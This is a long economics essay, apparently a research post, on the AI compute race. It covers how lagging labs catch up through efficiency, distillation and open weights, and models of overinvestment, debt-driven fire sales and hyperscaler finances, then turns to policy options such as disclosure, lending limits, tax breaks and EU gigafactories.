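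Some followers have matched earlier models with much less computing. By the companies' own figures, DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024, while Meta used about 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. V3 was at least as good on most tests, even though DeepSeek trained it on a weaker version of the Nvidia chip that Meta used. V3 needed less computing partly because it runs only a small part of its network for each piece of text, a design known as a mixture of experts.

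The leaders also rely more on better methods than on larger training runs. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At typical efficiency, about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Those chips would provide less than 3% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

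That seems to put the final training run within reach of many companies. The forum user backslashN worries about this in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), because proposals to control AI by monitoring large data centres assume that dangerous models need far more compute. Vladimir Nesov points out in reply that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

A new method closes the gap only if the follower has it and the leader doesn't, or if it spreads from the leader to the follower. A compute-poor follower may also gain less than the leader from the same method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale and help more as training runs grow. In an invented example, a mixture of experts multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in one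 100,000 times larger. The follower might also miss such a method, because its own small experiments would make the idea look useless.

### Copying the leaders

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a more capable one, the teacher. The student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's expensive training without repeating the trial and error that went into it. This is quick and cheap, but it requires access to an existing teacher, so it is better suited to following closely than to taking the lead.

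Distillation may explain part of Moonshot's success. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his claim that Moonshot switched methods of access to avoid detection and used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American law bars Chinese firms from buying. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that a lab can reach the frontier with little compute, since it depended on both a leader's model and some of the best chips.

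Leading developers can make their models harder to copy. Z.AI had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a model three or four times that size.

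Open-weight models help latecomers too. A company can download one and adapt it, which saves most of the cost of training from scratch. A developer that publishes its own weights can let other companies supply the chips needed to serve users. One of those companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. According to Cloutier and colleagues, that is twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers in March 2026.

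But Zhang, Zhang and Xu note that most of the revenue from open-weight models on OpenRouter goes to the companies that host them. A developer can therefore have a popular model close to the frontier but earn little from it. The money for its next model then has to come from elsewhere, such as investors, a parent company or a government.

### Plenty of chips: xAI and Meta

xAI started in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, but it could afford to build quickly. In 2024 the company installed 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account, and ran gas turbines on the site so that it didn't have to wait for a full grid connection. It doubled the number of chips about three months later. By July 2025 its Grok 4 model was at the top of a widely used index of capability, about two years after the company started.

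OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Grok 4 on that index the next month. xAI had reached the frontier despite starting late, but staying there was harder. It kept adding computing capacity, but its compute didn't give it a lasting lead in models, and Anthropic now rents some of that capacity.

Meta had far more money and an earlier start. Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed frontier in July 2024, but DeepSeek overtook Meta's models within months. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. By mid-2025 Meta had only 9% of business use, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, although its capital spending for the year was more than five times xAI's.

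The case is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than those figures suggest. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, so its AI researchers had only some of the chips it bought. Meta still had much more compute than DeepSeek, however, and Zuckerberg evidently thought the problem was partly staffing. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to help run a new AI lab.

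Meta returned to the race in 2026 with Muse, a personal agent for consumers. It could afford another attempt after one generation of models failed, which a small developer often can't. Adept, a start-up, gave up building its own large models in 2024 and had no second chance. Compute and cash may therefore matter more for how many attempts a company gets than for any single model.

### What a shortage of compute still costs

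Developers use most of a frontier model's compute on experiments before the final training run. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion. Zhang, Zhang and Xu calculate that each company spent more than ten times the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released that year. A developer that can afford only the final run has to guess which methods will work or learn them from someone else.

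One way to estimate the effect is a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses. The speed of progress in algorithms is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A lab with the same labour as the leader but half the research compute would advance at 73% of the leader's speed. With a tenth of the compute, it would advance at 35%, and it would need about 6.6 times as much labour to match the leader's speed. These figures are only a guide because they rest on assumed exponents for labour and compute. They also leave out ideas learned from rivals, which help a follower more than a leader.

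AI systems now do some AI research, which could widen the gap between leading and lagging labs. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because Anthropic also had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. Under either explanation, a lab with plenty of chips has an advantage, since automated researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas.

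Serving customers is also taking more compute. The average request from programming agents on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. A compute-poor developer may have to ration an excellent model, as Anthropic did in 2026, and lose customers while the model is still near the frontier.

Chinese developers have been renting some of the compute they can't buy. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 threatens this by using licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times, the rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027. People familiar with Moonshot said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely.

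The longer gap between releases would matter even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because a model falls further behind every day until its successor arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. If every major Moonshot model started 64 days behind, the company would be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with one a year. The eight-month lag is close to the nine months in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

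Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed people, and the company has an interest in making the rule look either harmful or futile, depending on its audience. Its releases in 2027 will be better evidence. The rule cuts developers' compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their researchers or products, which did not happen in the cases of Microsoft, Apple and Anthropic. But American labs are also making distillation harder, so if Chinese models fall behind, it will be difficult to tell how much of the delay comes from having fewer chips.

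## Whether the race builds too much, and who survives a bust

Almost any developer that is short of chips would benefit from more, even if the industry as a whole already has enough. Whether the industry is overinvesting depends on whether the benchmark is the best level of investment for a single firm, for all the firms together, or for society, including the firms' customers.

The example of the two cloud companies that sell identical compute illustrates the difference. Each gigawatt costs $8 billion a year and earns $20 billion a year minus $1 billion for every gigawatt in use. Customers gain what the compute is worth to them minus what they pay for it.

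| Who chooses the capacity | Gigawatts | Firms' profit, $ billion a year | Customers' gain, $ billion a year | Total, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm for itself | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| The two firms jointly | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| A planner acting for society | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Neither firm could do better by changing its own 4 gigawatts. Yet together they have built 2 gigawatts too many for their shareholders as a group and 4 too few for society. An investor who calls the race wasteful and a customer who wants more data centres can both be right. (The totals leave out harm to outsiders, such as dearer electricity for a data centre's neighbours, which would lower the best level for society.)

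Idle servers after a slump wouldn't prove that firms had been wrong to build, because an investment should be judged by the odds when they made the decision. A data centre that costs $100 billion and has an even chance of being worth $180 billion or $60 billion is a good investment, since it is worth $120 billion on average, but its owner will lose money half of the time.

### Business stealing and benefits that nobody pays for

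A firm that expands takes business from its rivals, and because it ignores their lost profit, it tends to invest too much. It also benefits customers through lower prices or better products, but it can't charge them for the whole benefit, which pushes it towards investing too little. Michael Spence analysed the problem in 1976, and in 1986 Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston applied the analysis to firms entering a market.

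Suppose that each company in the compute example also has to spend $5 billion a year on its own software, and that companies enter as long as they can make a profit. Four companies enter, and the fourth makes $0.76 billion a year after paying for its software. Its entry reduces the other three's combined profit by $9.72 billion a year and benefits customers by $5.58 billion, which leaves society $3.38 billion a year worse off. If companies still chose their own capacity, society would be best off with two of them.

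Together, the four companies still run only 9.6 gigawatts, while the planner would choose 12. A market can therefore have too many firms and too little capacity at once. In AI, training costs correspond to the software cost. Several labs each pay to develop a similar frontier model, which may be wasteful even if the world needs more chips to run the models. A newcomer with a distinctive product does more good because customers also gain from the wider choice, and in that case too few firms may enter.

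### A contest financed by debt

*The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, estimates that the AI industry invests about 1.5 times the efficient level. The ratio rises to around three when demand is less elastic, so that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions, as in a Tullock contest, so each spends partly to take a share from the others. They also borrow money and own stakes in one another. Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's numerical values to fit company accounts and disclosed deals.

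If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess. That would be about $270 billion of the roughly $800 billion that the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026. At three times the efficient level, the excess would be about $530 billion. These amounts are only a rough indication of scale, because the ratios describe the model's whole race rather than one year's capex.

Demand matters this much because it determines how quickly extra capacity loses value. If capacity grows by 10% and the elasticity of demand is 2, the price falls by about 5% and the industry's revenue rises by 5%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price falls by 17% and revenue falls by 9%. A firm may still gain by expanding in the second case, but mostly at its rivals' expense.

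Recent experience looks more like the elastic case. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the study of the OpenRouter marketplace, estimates that the price of a given level of capability has fallen by about 70% a year, and spending on OpenRouter has risen sharply. But customers were also discovering new uses for AI, so the growth in spending doesn't show how they would respond to lower prices alone.

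The 1.5 figure also depends on how much of the market the winners take. Rungcharoenkitkul assumes a winner-take-most market, but cloud companies have so far gained business roughly in proportion to what they spend. If that continues, the incentive to overbuild is weaker than in the model.

Debt makes a bust worse because AI hardware is specialised. The natural buyers of one AI firm's chips are other AI firms, which are likely to be in trouble at the same time. Suppose three firms each own hardware worth $100 billion in normal times and owe $70 billion, $55 billion and $30 billion. Demand falls, and each firm's hardware is now worth $65 billion. The firm that owes $70 billion fails, and its lenders sell its hardware, which lowers the value of each remaining firm's hardware to $50 billion. The firm that owes $55 billion then fails too. Its lenders also sell, and the value drops to $38 billion,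 which is still enough to cover the third firm's $30 billion debt, so only that firm survives.

This is a fire sale, illustrated with invented numbers. If buyers outside the industry had been willing to pay $65 billion, only one firm would have failed. Lenders can also stop the spiral by waiting, which they may prefer if customers are still paying for the capacity.

Losses also spread through shareholdings between firms. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes chipmakers and hyperscalers that buy shares in labs or neoclouds, which in turn commit to buying chips or compute for several years. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything. If the lab then fails, the chipmaker loses both the value of its shares and the lab's future orders. In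 Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis, one firm's failure spreads more easily when the network of deals is more concentrated. OpenAI is a large customer of Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon, so the real network is concentrated around at least one firm.

In the model, the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely, and only a strong rise in productivity can sustain the boom. The BIS adds that shortages of chips, electricity and grid equipment can worsen overinvestment, because firms sign long contracts to secure supply and then have to pay even if demand is lower than expected.

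The annual report also considers a bad outcome in which AI delivers half the expected productivity and investors withdraw some of their financing. The sector's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) shrinks as firms commit more capex, and could become negative. This surplus measures only what is good for the industry and leaves out what customers gain from cheap compute, so AI could lose money for investors and still benefit society, much as fibre networks did.

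### How earlier booms ended

The BIS compares the AI race to the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and the later fall in investment caused a recession. According to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*, Rungcharoenkitkul thinks the AI race is on track to surpass earlier technological booms.

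Aldasoro and colleagues, also at the BIS, were calmer in January 2026. They compared AI with a different set of booms and put the rise in AI investment at around 1% of American GDP. Relative to GDP, that was about half the size of the dot-com boom and less than a fifth the size of the booms in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s. The comparison is now out of date, since the five hyperscalers' capex alone is forecast at 2.4% of GDP for 2026, though the two measures differ.

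The size of a boom may not matter much to how far growth falls afterward. On average, GDP growth was more than one percentage point lower in the year after these booms ended than during them. The largest drop followed the dot-com boom, which was among the smaller ones.

Both comparisons suffer from selection bias. People remember a boom as a mania because it ended in a crash, so a surge in investment that levels off quietly is unlikely to be chosen as a comparison. The history is useful for estimating how much damage a bust would do, but of little use for estimating how likely one is.

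### Too few improvements in models

In the same study of OpenRouter, Zhang, Zhang and Xu conclude that developers invest too little in the race to release better models. A closed developer that improves its model wins customers from other closed developers, which lose profit. It also wins customers from cheap alternatives, such as open-weight models and free services, whose suppliers earn little from those customers. The three leading closed developers each have about 27% of the market and the alternatives have the remaining 19%, so about 74% of the customers that one of the three wins come from the other two.

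Under the paper's assumptions about demand and pricing, this percentage is also the ratio of business stealing to the benefit that customers get without paying:

(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s) = 0.54 / 0.73 = 0.74

Here s is the developer's own share and s₀ is the alternatives' share. Because the ratio is below one, the unpaid benefit is larger than the harm to rivals, and a planner would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than the developer does. In the paper's game of release dates, competing developers release models more often than a cartel would but less often than a planner would. Like the two firms with 8 gigawatts, they do more than would maximize their joint profit but less than would be best for society.

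The conclusion depends more on the assumptions than on the data. With this kind of demand and pricing, the ratio is always below one if the alternatives have any customers, and the data only determine how far below. When Zhang, Zhang and Xu drop the pricing assumption and use several estimates of how strongly customers respond to price, with profit margins of 40–80%, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89. That is better evidence, but none of the estimates comes from a real experiment with prices. The calculation also treats rivals' investment plans as fixed.

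The ratio rose from 0.64 in the period up to May 2025 to 0.79 afterwards, because the alternatives lost market share. If they lost the rest of it, every customer that a developer won would come from a closed rival, and the case for underinvestment would disappear. A narrower gap between open-weight models and the frontier would lower the ratio, to 0.51 in one of the paper's calculations.

Rungcharoenkitkul and the three OpenRouter researchers can both be right, because they study different assets. A second data centre often provides the same compute as the first, while a better model gives customers something they couldn't buy before. The study of models also leaves out debt, bankruptcies and fire sales. Firms could build too many data centres in pursuit of a few dominant positions and still invest too little in improving models. The two conclusions would conflict only to the extent that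 faster improvement requires more data centres, since a planner who wanted better models would then want more compute for research.

### What capex says about productivity

Wachter and Wachter reach their estimate of a 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity by assuming that the last dollar of investment just breaks even. They start with the $155 billion that the five hyperscalers spent in 2022. If AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending only replaced what wore out, the firms owned $620 billion of capital (K). Their actual and projected investment for 2024–27 (I) comes to $2,452 billion. If the firms raise their capital by a factor of m in the first year and then maintain it,

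m = (I/K + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ)

where δ is the rate of depreciation, 0.25. The result is 2.7, and in the model the best stock of capital grows in proportion to productivity.

The inference depends on how much of the investment is due to racing. If a third of the investment since 2024 is excess, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, only $1,635 billion reflects expected productivity and the factor falls to 1.9. If two thirds is excess, it falls to 1.2. But these lower factors hold only if the hyperscalers weren't racing in 2022. If they were already overbuilding by the same proportion, the excess cancels out and the factor stays at 2.7. An increase in rivalry therefore weakens the inference, and rivalry has probably increased since ChatGPT appeared.

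The two economists acknowledge the problem, along with the possibility that managers are too optimistic. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These factors are still high, but the check doesn't remove the effect of rivalry, because a firm that plans to take customers from the other four also needs more capital. Five such plans can't all succeed. The average of the five factors, weighted by the firms' initial capital, is again 2.7, so the check can't show whether the plans are compatible.

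Other errors would make 2.7 too low. Firms with market power may hold capacity back to keep prices high, and some managers are cautious. If firms expect to earn more than their cost of capital on the last dollar they invest, the productivity gain they expect must be larger than estimated.

Capex could also fall sharply without anyone having overbuilt. In one of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, AI productivity doesn't jump again after the present boom. Once the firms have enough capital, they only need to replace what wears out, which would cost $441 billion a year, 60% less than the $1,090 billion projected for 2027. Hyperscalers could be healthy while the companies that make their chips and build their data centres lost more than half of the work.

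### Why the larger firm may leave first

A lasting fall in demand would eventually force some capacity to close. Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1985 that the largest firm can be the first to leave the market, even if it has the same costs per unit as its rival.

Suppose one cloud company has 6 gigawatts of capacity and another has 3. Running a gigawatt and replacing its worn-out chips costs $8 billion a year. Each gigawatt again earns $20 billion minus $1 billion for every gigawatt in use, but the $20 billion now falls by $1 billion every year. Each company must either keep all its capacity or close. The table begins in year 4, the first in which the two together lose money.

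| Year | Larger firm's profit if both stay | Smaller firm's profit if both stay | Larger firm's profit alone | Smaller firm's profit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | −3 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | −12 | −6 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | −18 | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| 7 | −24 | −12 | −6 | 6 |
| 8 | −30 | −15 | −12 | 3 |

By year 6 the larger company can't make a profit even with the market to itself, so it will be gone. The smaller one can then earn $18 billion over three years, so it would accept a $6 billion loss in year 5 to get there. The larger company knows this, so it has no reason to stay in year 5 or, by the same reasoning, in year 4. It closes as soon as the two begin to lose money.

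This outcome is the reverse of the one in the capacity model by Besanko and colleagues, where the smaller firm retreats after a race. In that model demand remains large enough for the leader, but here the market shrinks until it can support only a small company. Ghemawat and Nalebuff later considered firms that can close capacity in steps, as a cloud company can by not replacing old servers. In that case, the larger firm shrinks first, until it is the same size as its rival.

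The result holds only if the decline is long and predictable and the smaller firm can cover its losses while it waits. The memory-chip slumps were temporary, and Samsung, the largest producer, outlasted Qimonda and Elpida because it had lower costs and more money. A slump in AI would probably resemble those slumps more than this model. If so, survival would depend less on size than on cash and debt.

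### Who could pay for a slump

For now, demand is strong. In the September quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Even so, three of the four largest spenders used more cash than they brought in. The last column of the table compares the shortfall with the quarter's capex.

| | Free cash flow, July–September 2026, $ billion | Cut in capex that would have closed the gap |
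|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18.6 | None |
| Meta | −2.1 | 6% |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | 18% |
| Amazon | −33.5 | 43% |

Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine, and the company was also stockpiling the AI chips it sells. Amazon's shortfall is harder to attribute to special circumstances. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between Microsoft and rivals that must rely more on capital markets.

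All four have large older businesses, such as advertising, software and retail, that would keep bringing in money if AI demand fell. They could also stop ordering chips. 王 cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that, if building continues, free operating cash flow will be negative in 2026 and 2027 at the six companies it counts as hyperscalers (the usual five and SpaceX) and may not recover until 2029.

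Commitments are the main limit on how quickly the companies could stop spending. Microsoft's leases that had yet to begin grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, by Wachter and Wachter's count. Alphabet's purchase commitments are even larger. The Bank of England puts the six companies' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, which includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). This isn't a forecast of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026), and the companies will get something for most of the money. But the total is about five times what the five largest spenders are investing this year.

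Hyperscalers can still borrow easily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that their AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

Oracle is in a weaker position. It has forecast revenue of $90 billion for the year to May 2027, and Wachter and Wachter estimate its 2027 capex at $105 billion. In February 2026 Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme to pay for the expansion. Much of the new capacity is for OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would have to find other customers in a market that had just lost OpenAI's demand.

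Neoclouds have less other income to cover losses, because they mostly rent out chips. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds recently yielded 15%. A neocloud that borrowed $10 billion at that rate to buy chips that lose a quarter of their value in a year would need to earn $4 billion above its running costs that year to break even. A hyperscaler that borrowed at 5% would need $3 billion, so it could rent out the same chips profitably at prices that would lose a neocloud money.

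AI labs face a different mismatch, because their compute commitments run for years while many of their customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic's cash, including what it raised in November, is about three times its compute bill for the next twelve months, so it could get through a bad year. OpenAI was still losing money early in 2026 and depends more on investors continuing to fund it.

The risk differs by layer of the industry, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* also argues. Leading chipmakers already earn large profits, and the biggest cloud companies have strong balance sheets. The paper finds more signs of a bubble in highly valued private labs, speculative data-centre projects and AI applications with thin profits.

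Some of the losses from a bust would fall on less prominent firms. The BIS notes that outside developers build many data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. If a hyperscaler uses such a clause, the developer and its lenders are left with an empty building. The engineering and construction contractors have comparatively weak balance sheets.

Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through banks or bond markets, have become a large source of money for AI. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that these funds had lent AI-related companies more than $200 billion by early 2026, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. The loans last 4.7 years on average. Chips that lose a quarter of their value each year would by then be worth only 26% of their original price, so a lender relying on them as collateral needs the borrower to repay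 most of the loan well before the end. (Fewer than half of the loans have any collateral, and many of the borrowers are software companies.)

AI companies pay about the same interest margin on these loans as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. Aldasoro and colleagues think this contradicts the very high share prices of AI companies, and suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. But both prices could be right. If an AI company is as likely to default as an ordinary one but could become ten times as valuable, its lenders should charge the ordinary rate and its shareholders should pay much more. The worry is that AI companies are more likely to default than lenders think, particularly since so many of them depend on the same few customers.

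### When a laggard could buy cheaply

A firm that held back would enter a slump with fewer idle servers and, if it saved the money, more cash. In the fire-sale example, it could buy hardware for $38 billion that would be worth $100 billion in normal times. Whether this is a bargain depends on how long the slump lasts. If the hardware earned nothing during the slump and lost a quarter of its value each year, a buyer who needed a 10% annual return would get it only if demand recovered within about two and a half years. For a building bought at the same discount and losing 4% of its value a year, the limit would be about seven years.

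A lagging firm may not need to buy assets to benefit from a bust. When Microsoft gave up sites in 2025, its rivals took them over without waiting for a bankruptcy, and many more sites would become available if hyperscalers used their exit clauses. Falling rents would help a firm such as Apple, which buys AI from others, once its contracts came up for renewal. They would also help a developer that rents its chips, unless it had already committed to years of payments at boom prices.

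But the slump that makes compute cheap may also hurt the buyer. If customers have lost interest in AI, a laggard has little use for extra chips. It benefits most from a mainly financial slump, in which demand holds up but indebted owners have to sell. Global Crossing's cables, for example, were still carrying traffic when Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought control of the company.

After a bust, a lagging firm that depends on outside money might be unable to buy compute even at low prices. Lenders who have just lost money on one AI company tend to avoid the others, including careful ones. An unprofitable lab that had spent modestly would have fewer idle data centres of its own, but it could still run out of cash just when compute was cheapest.

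A firm's contracts can also expose it to a bust. Microsoft has the strongest cash flow of the large builders, but it has a stake in Anthropic and has sold years of future capacity to both Anthropic and OpenAI. A failure at either lab would cost it revenue even if its own spending had been prudent. A lab that rents chips from a neocloud could lose access to them if the neocloud's lenders seized them, and a contractor building a lab's new data centre could go bankrupt before finishing it.

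## What governments and firms can do about the race

The remedy depends on what is wrong with the race, and the models differ on that. If debt is what makes a bust dangerous, the remedy is financial. If firms spend mainly to take business from one another, a tax or an agreed limit might leave them no worse off, though customers who want more compute would lose out. If the danger comes from the technology itself, how fast labs improve their AI models matters more than how many data centres there are.

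### Making debts and circular deals visible

In the model of a debt-financed contest, firms that own stakes in one another can fail together. Lenders can charge for that risk only if they know about these ties. Governments could therefore require chipmakers and cloud companies to separately report their sales to customers they have funded.

Leases need similar treatment, because a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins. Some tenants have also committed to more than their leases suggest. In October 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion data-centre project in Louisiana into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but Meta has promised the owners a capped payment if it leaves within sixteen years and the site has lost value.

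Better disclosure would help a laggard with plenty of cash, since it has little to reveal, and would raise borrowing costs for a neocloud that depends on one customer. It could also make it harder for some laggards to catch up, if it made suppliers wary of guaranteeing their leases. Anthropic, for example, caught up in compute partly through Broadcom-guaranteed leases on Google's chips.

The main objection to disclosure is that it does not remove each firm's reason to build. It may even give firms another reason, because a commitment deters rivals more effectively when they can see it.

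The Bank of England has become more worried over the past year. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), it expected outside investors to finance about half of the coming AI investment, mostly through debt. In November 2026, according to Reuters, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for identifying, monitoring and reducing systemic risks, but its powers reach British banks much more easily than American hyperscalers. So far, the Bank has mainly added up the exposures and warned about them.

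### Lending limits and bailouts

The fire-sale example supports limits on borrowing. In that example, each firm's hardware fell in value from $100 billion to $65 billion, and one firm's forced sale ruined another. If lenders had lent no more than $60 billion against each firm's hardware, all three firms would have survived. The heaviest borrower would have had to build less or sell shares. A laggard with little debt would have lost only the chance to buy its rivals' hardware cheaply.

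International banking rules already limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower or group of connected borrowers, generally to 25% of the bank's core capital. Two companies can count as connected if one gets half of its revenue from the other, which might apply to a neocloud and a large AI lab. But the rules don't cover private credit funds, which have been lending to AI companies on a large scale. Tighter limits on banks could push more of the lending to those funds.

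Lenders have a reason to ignore all this if a government might rescue them. Suppose a data centre costs $130 billion and has an even chance of being worth $180 billion or $60 billion. It loses $10 billion on average, so nobody should build it for the financial return alone. The owners put in $20 billion and borrow the other $110 billion.

| | Lenders expect no rescue | Lenders expect a full rescue |
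|---|---|---|
| Repayment that lenders require, $ billion | 160 | 110 |
| Owners' average profit, $ billion | −10 | 15 |
| Taxpayers' average cost, $ billion | 0 | 25 |

The expectation of a government rescue can make a bad project profitable for its owners. It can also turn a game of chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm no longer bears the loss if everyone builds. A firm that holds back out of caution has to compete with subsidised capacity, and then loses the chance to buy that capacity cheaply after a bust.

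Governments find it hard to keep a promise not to intervene. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a government backstop for its borrowing. He reasoned that other labs would replace one that failed. That argument is weaker if several labs fail together and cause their lenders to fail too. But even then, a government can protect depositors and keep useful data centres running without saving the shareholders, since a bankrupt company's servers can stay in use, as Global Crossing's cables did.

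### Tax breaks

Most public money has so far gone towards speeding up the race. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the right of American companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the year they start using it. With a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 10%, deducting the cost of $100 billion of servers this way is worth about $3 billion more than spreading the deductions over the normal schedule. More than thirty states also offer tax incentives for data centres, and these can be worth more. An exemption from a 6% sales tax saves up to $6 billion on the same servers.

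The federal tax break favours profitable firms. Alphabet can use the deduction at once, while a lab or neocloud that is losing money has to carry it forward until it makes a profit. The tax break also encourages spending on the assets that wear out fastest, because ordinary buildings don't qualify.

In a Tullock contest, such a subsidy raises spending but leaves the firms' shares and profits unchanged. When four firms compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, a 3% subsidy raises their total spending from $750 billion to about $773 billion, and the government pays the extra $23 billion. A tax lowers spending, also without changing profits. With a 25-cent tax on every dollar of capex, the firms would build only $600 billion of capacity and pay $150 billion in tax, and each would still make a profit of $62.5 billion.

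The case for a tax depends on firms competing for a fixed prize. In the example of the two cloud companies, which build 8 gigawatts when society would want 12, a tax would make the shortage worse. A subsidy would help, but to bring capacity up to 12 gigawatts it would have to cover $6 billion of the $8 billion yearly cost of each gigawatt. Whether to tax or subsidise data centres therefore depends on how much of the spending only moves customers between firms, and nobody has measured that well. Governments also compete to attract data centres, so a state that ended its tax exemption while its neighbours kept theirs might lose the building work to them.

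### Must a country build early?

Countries that own little compute also face a version of the argument that laggards are doomed. The European Union is responding by helping to pay for large computing centres, which it calls AI gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. The whole programme would cost roughly 4% of what the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026.

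An AI gigafactory would have enough computing capacity to be useful to a developer. The European Commission originally described one as having about 100,000 advanced chips, several times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed for their final training runs. But frontier labs use far more computing capacity for experiments than for those runs, so a developer would need most of a gigafactory to itself for a long time.

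The theory behind building early is preemption, which applies poorly to chips because they lose value quickly. If a country spent €30 billion, three quarters of it on equipment that lost a quarter of its value each year, the equipment would be worth 42% of its original price after three years. Keeping it up to date would cost between €5 billion and €6 billion a year. A country that bought chips three years later would get a newer generation and might know better what it needed them for.

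Late entrants also succeeded in displays and memory chips, which is evidence against the claim that latecomers are shut out. But many of them had to accept years of losses, and AI might be different if a leading country's models speed up its own research.

A more serious worry is that another government might cut off access. A country that rents compute abroad depends on the supplier's government as well as the supplier, as the American rule on remote access to chips has shown Chinese developers. That is a reason to own some compute, as a country might keep emergency fuel, but the country doesn't have to build as much as its rivals for that purpose. European gigafactories that use American chips would still depend on American export policy for replacement chips.

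Grid connections, sites and skilled staff are the main things worth securing early, because they take a long time to get and last a long time. The European Union's envoy for industrial AI has instead proposed a target of 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, EUbusiness reported in November. Any target set as a share of world capacity draws a country into the race, because the cost of meeting it rises with everyone else's spending. If the world spent $1,000 billion on new capacity in a year, 15% of that capacity would cost $150 billion.

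### When restraint is a cartel

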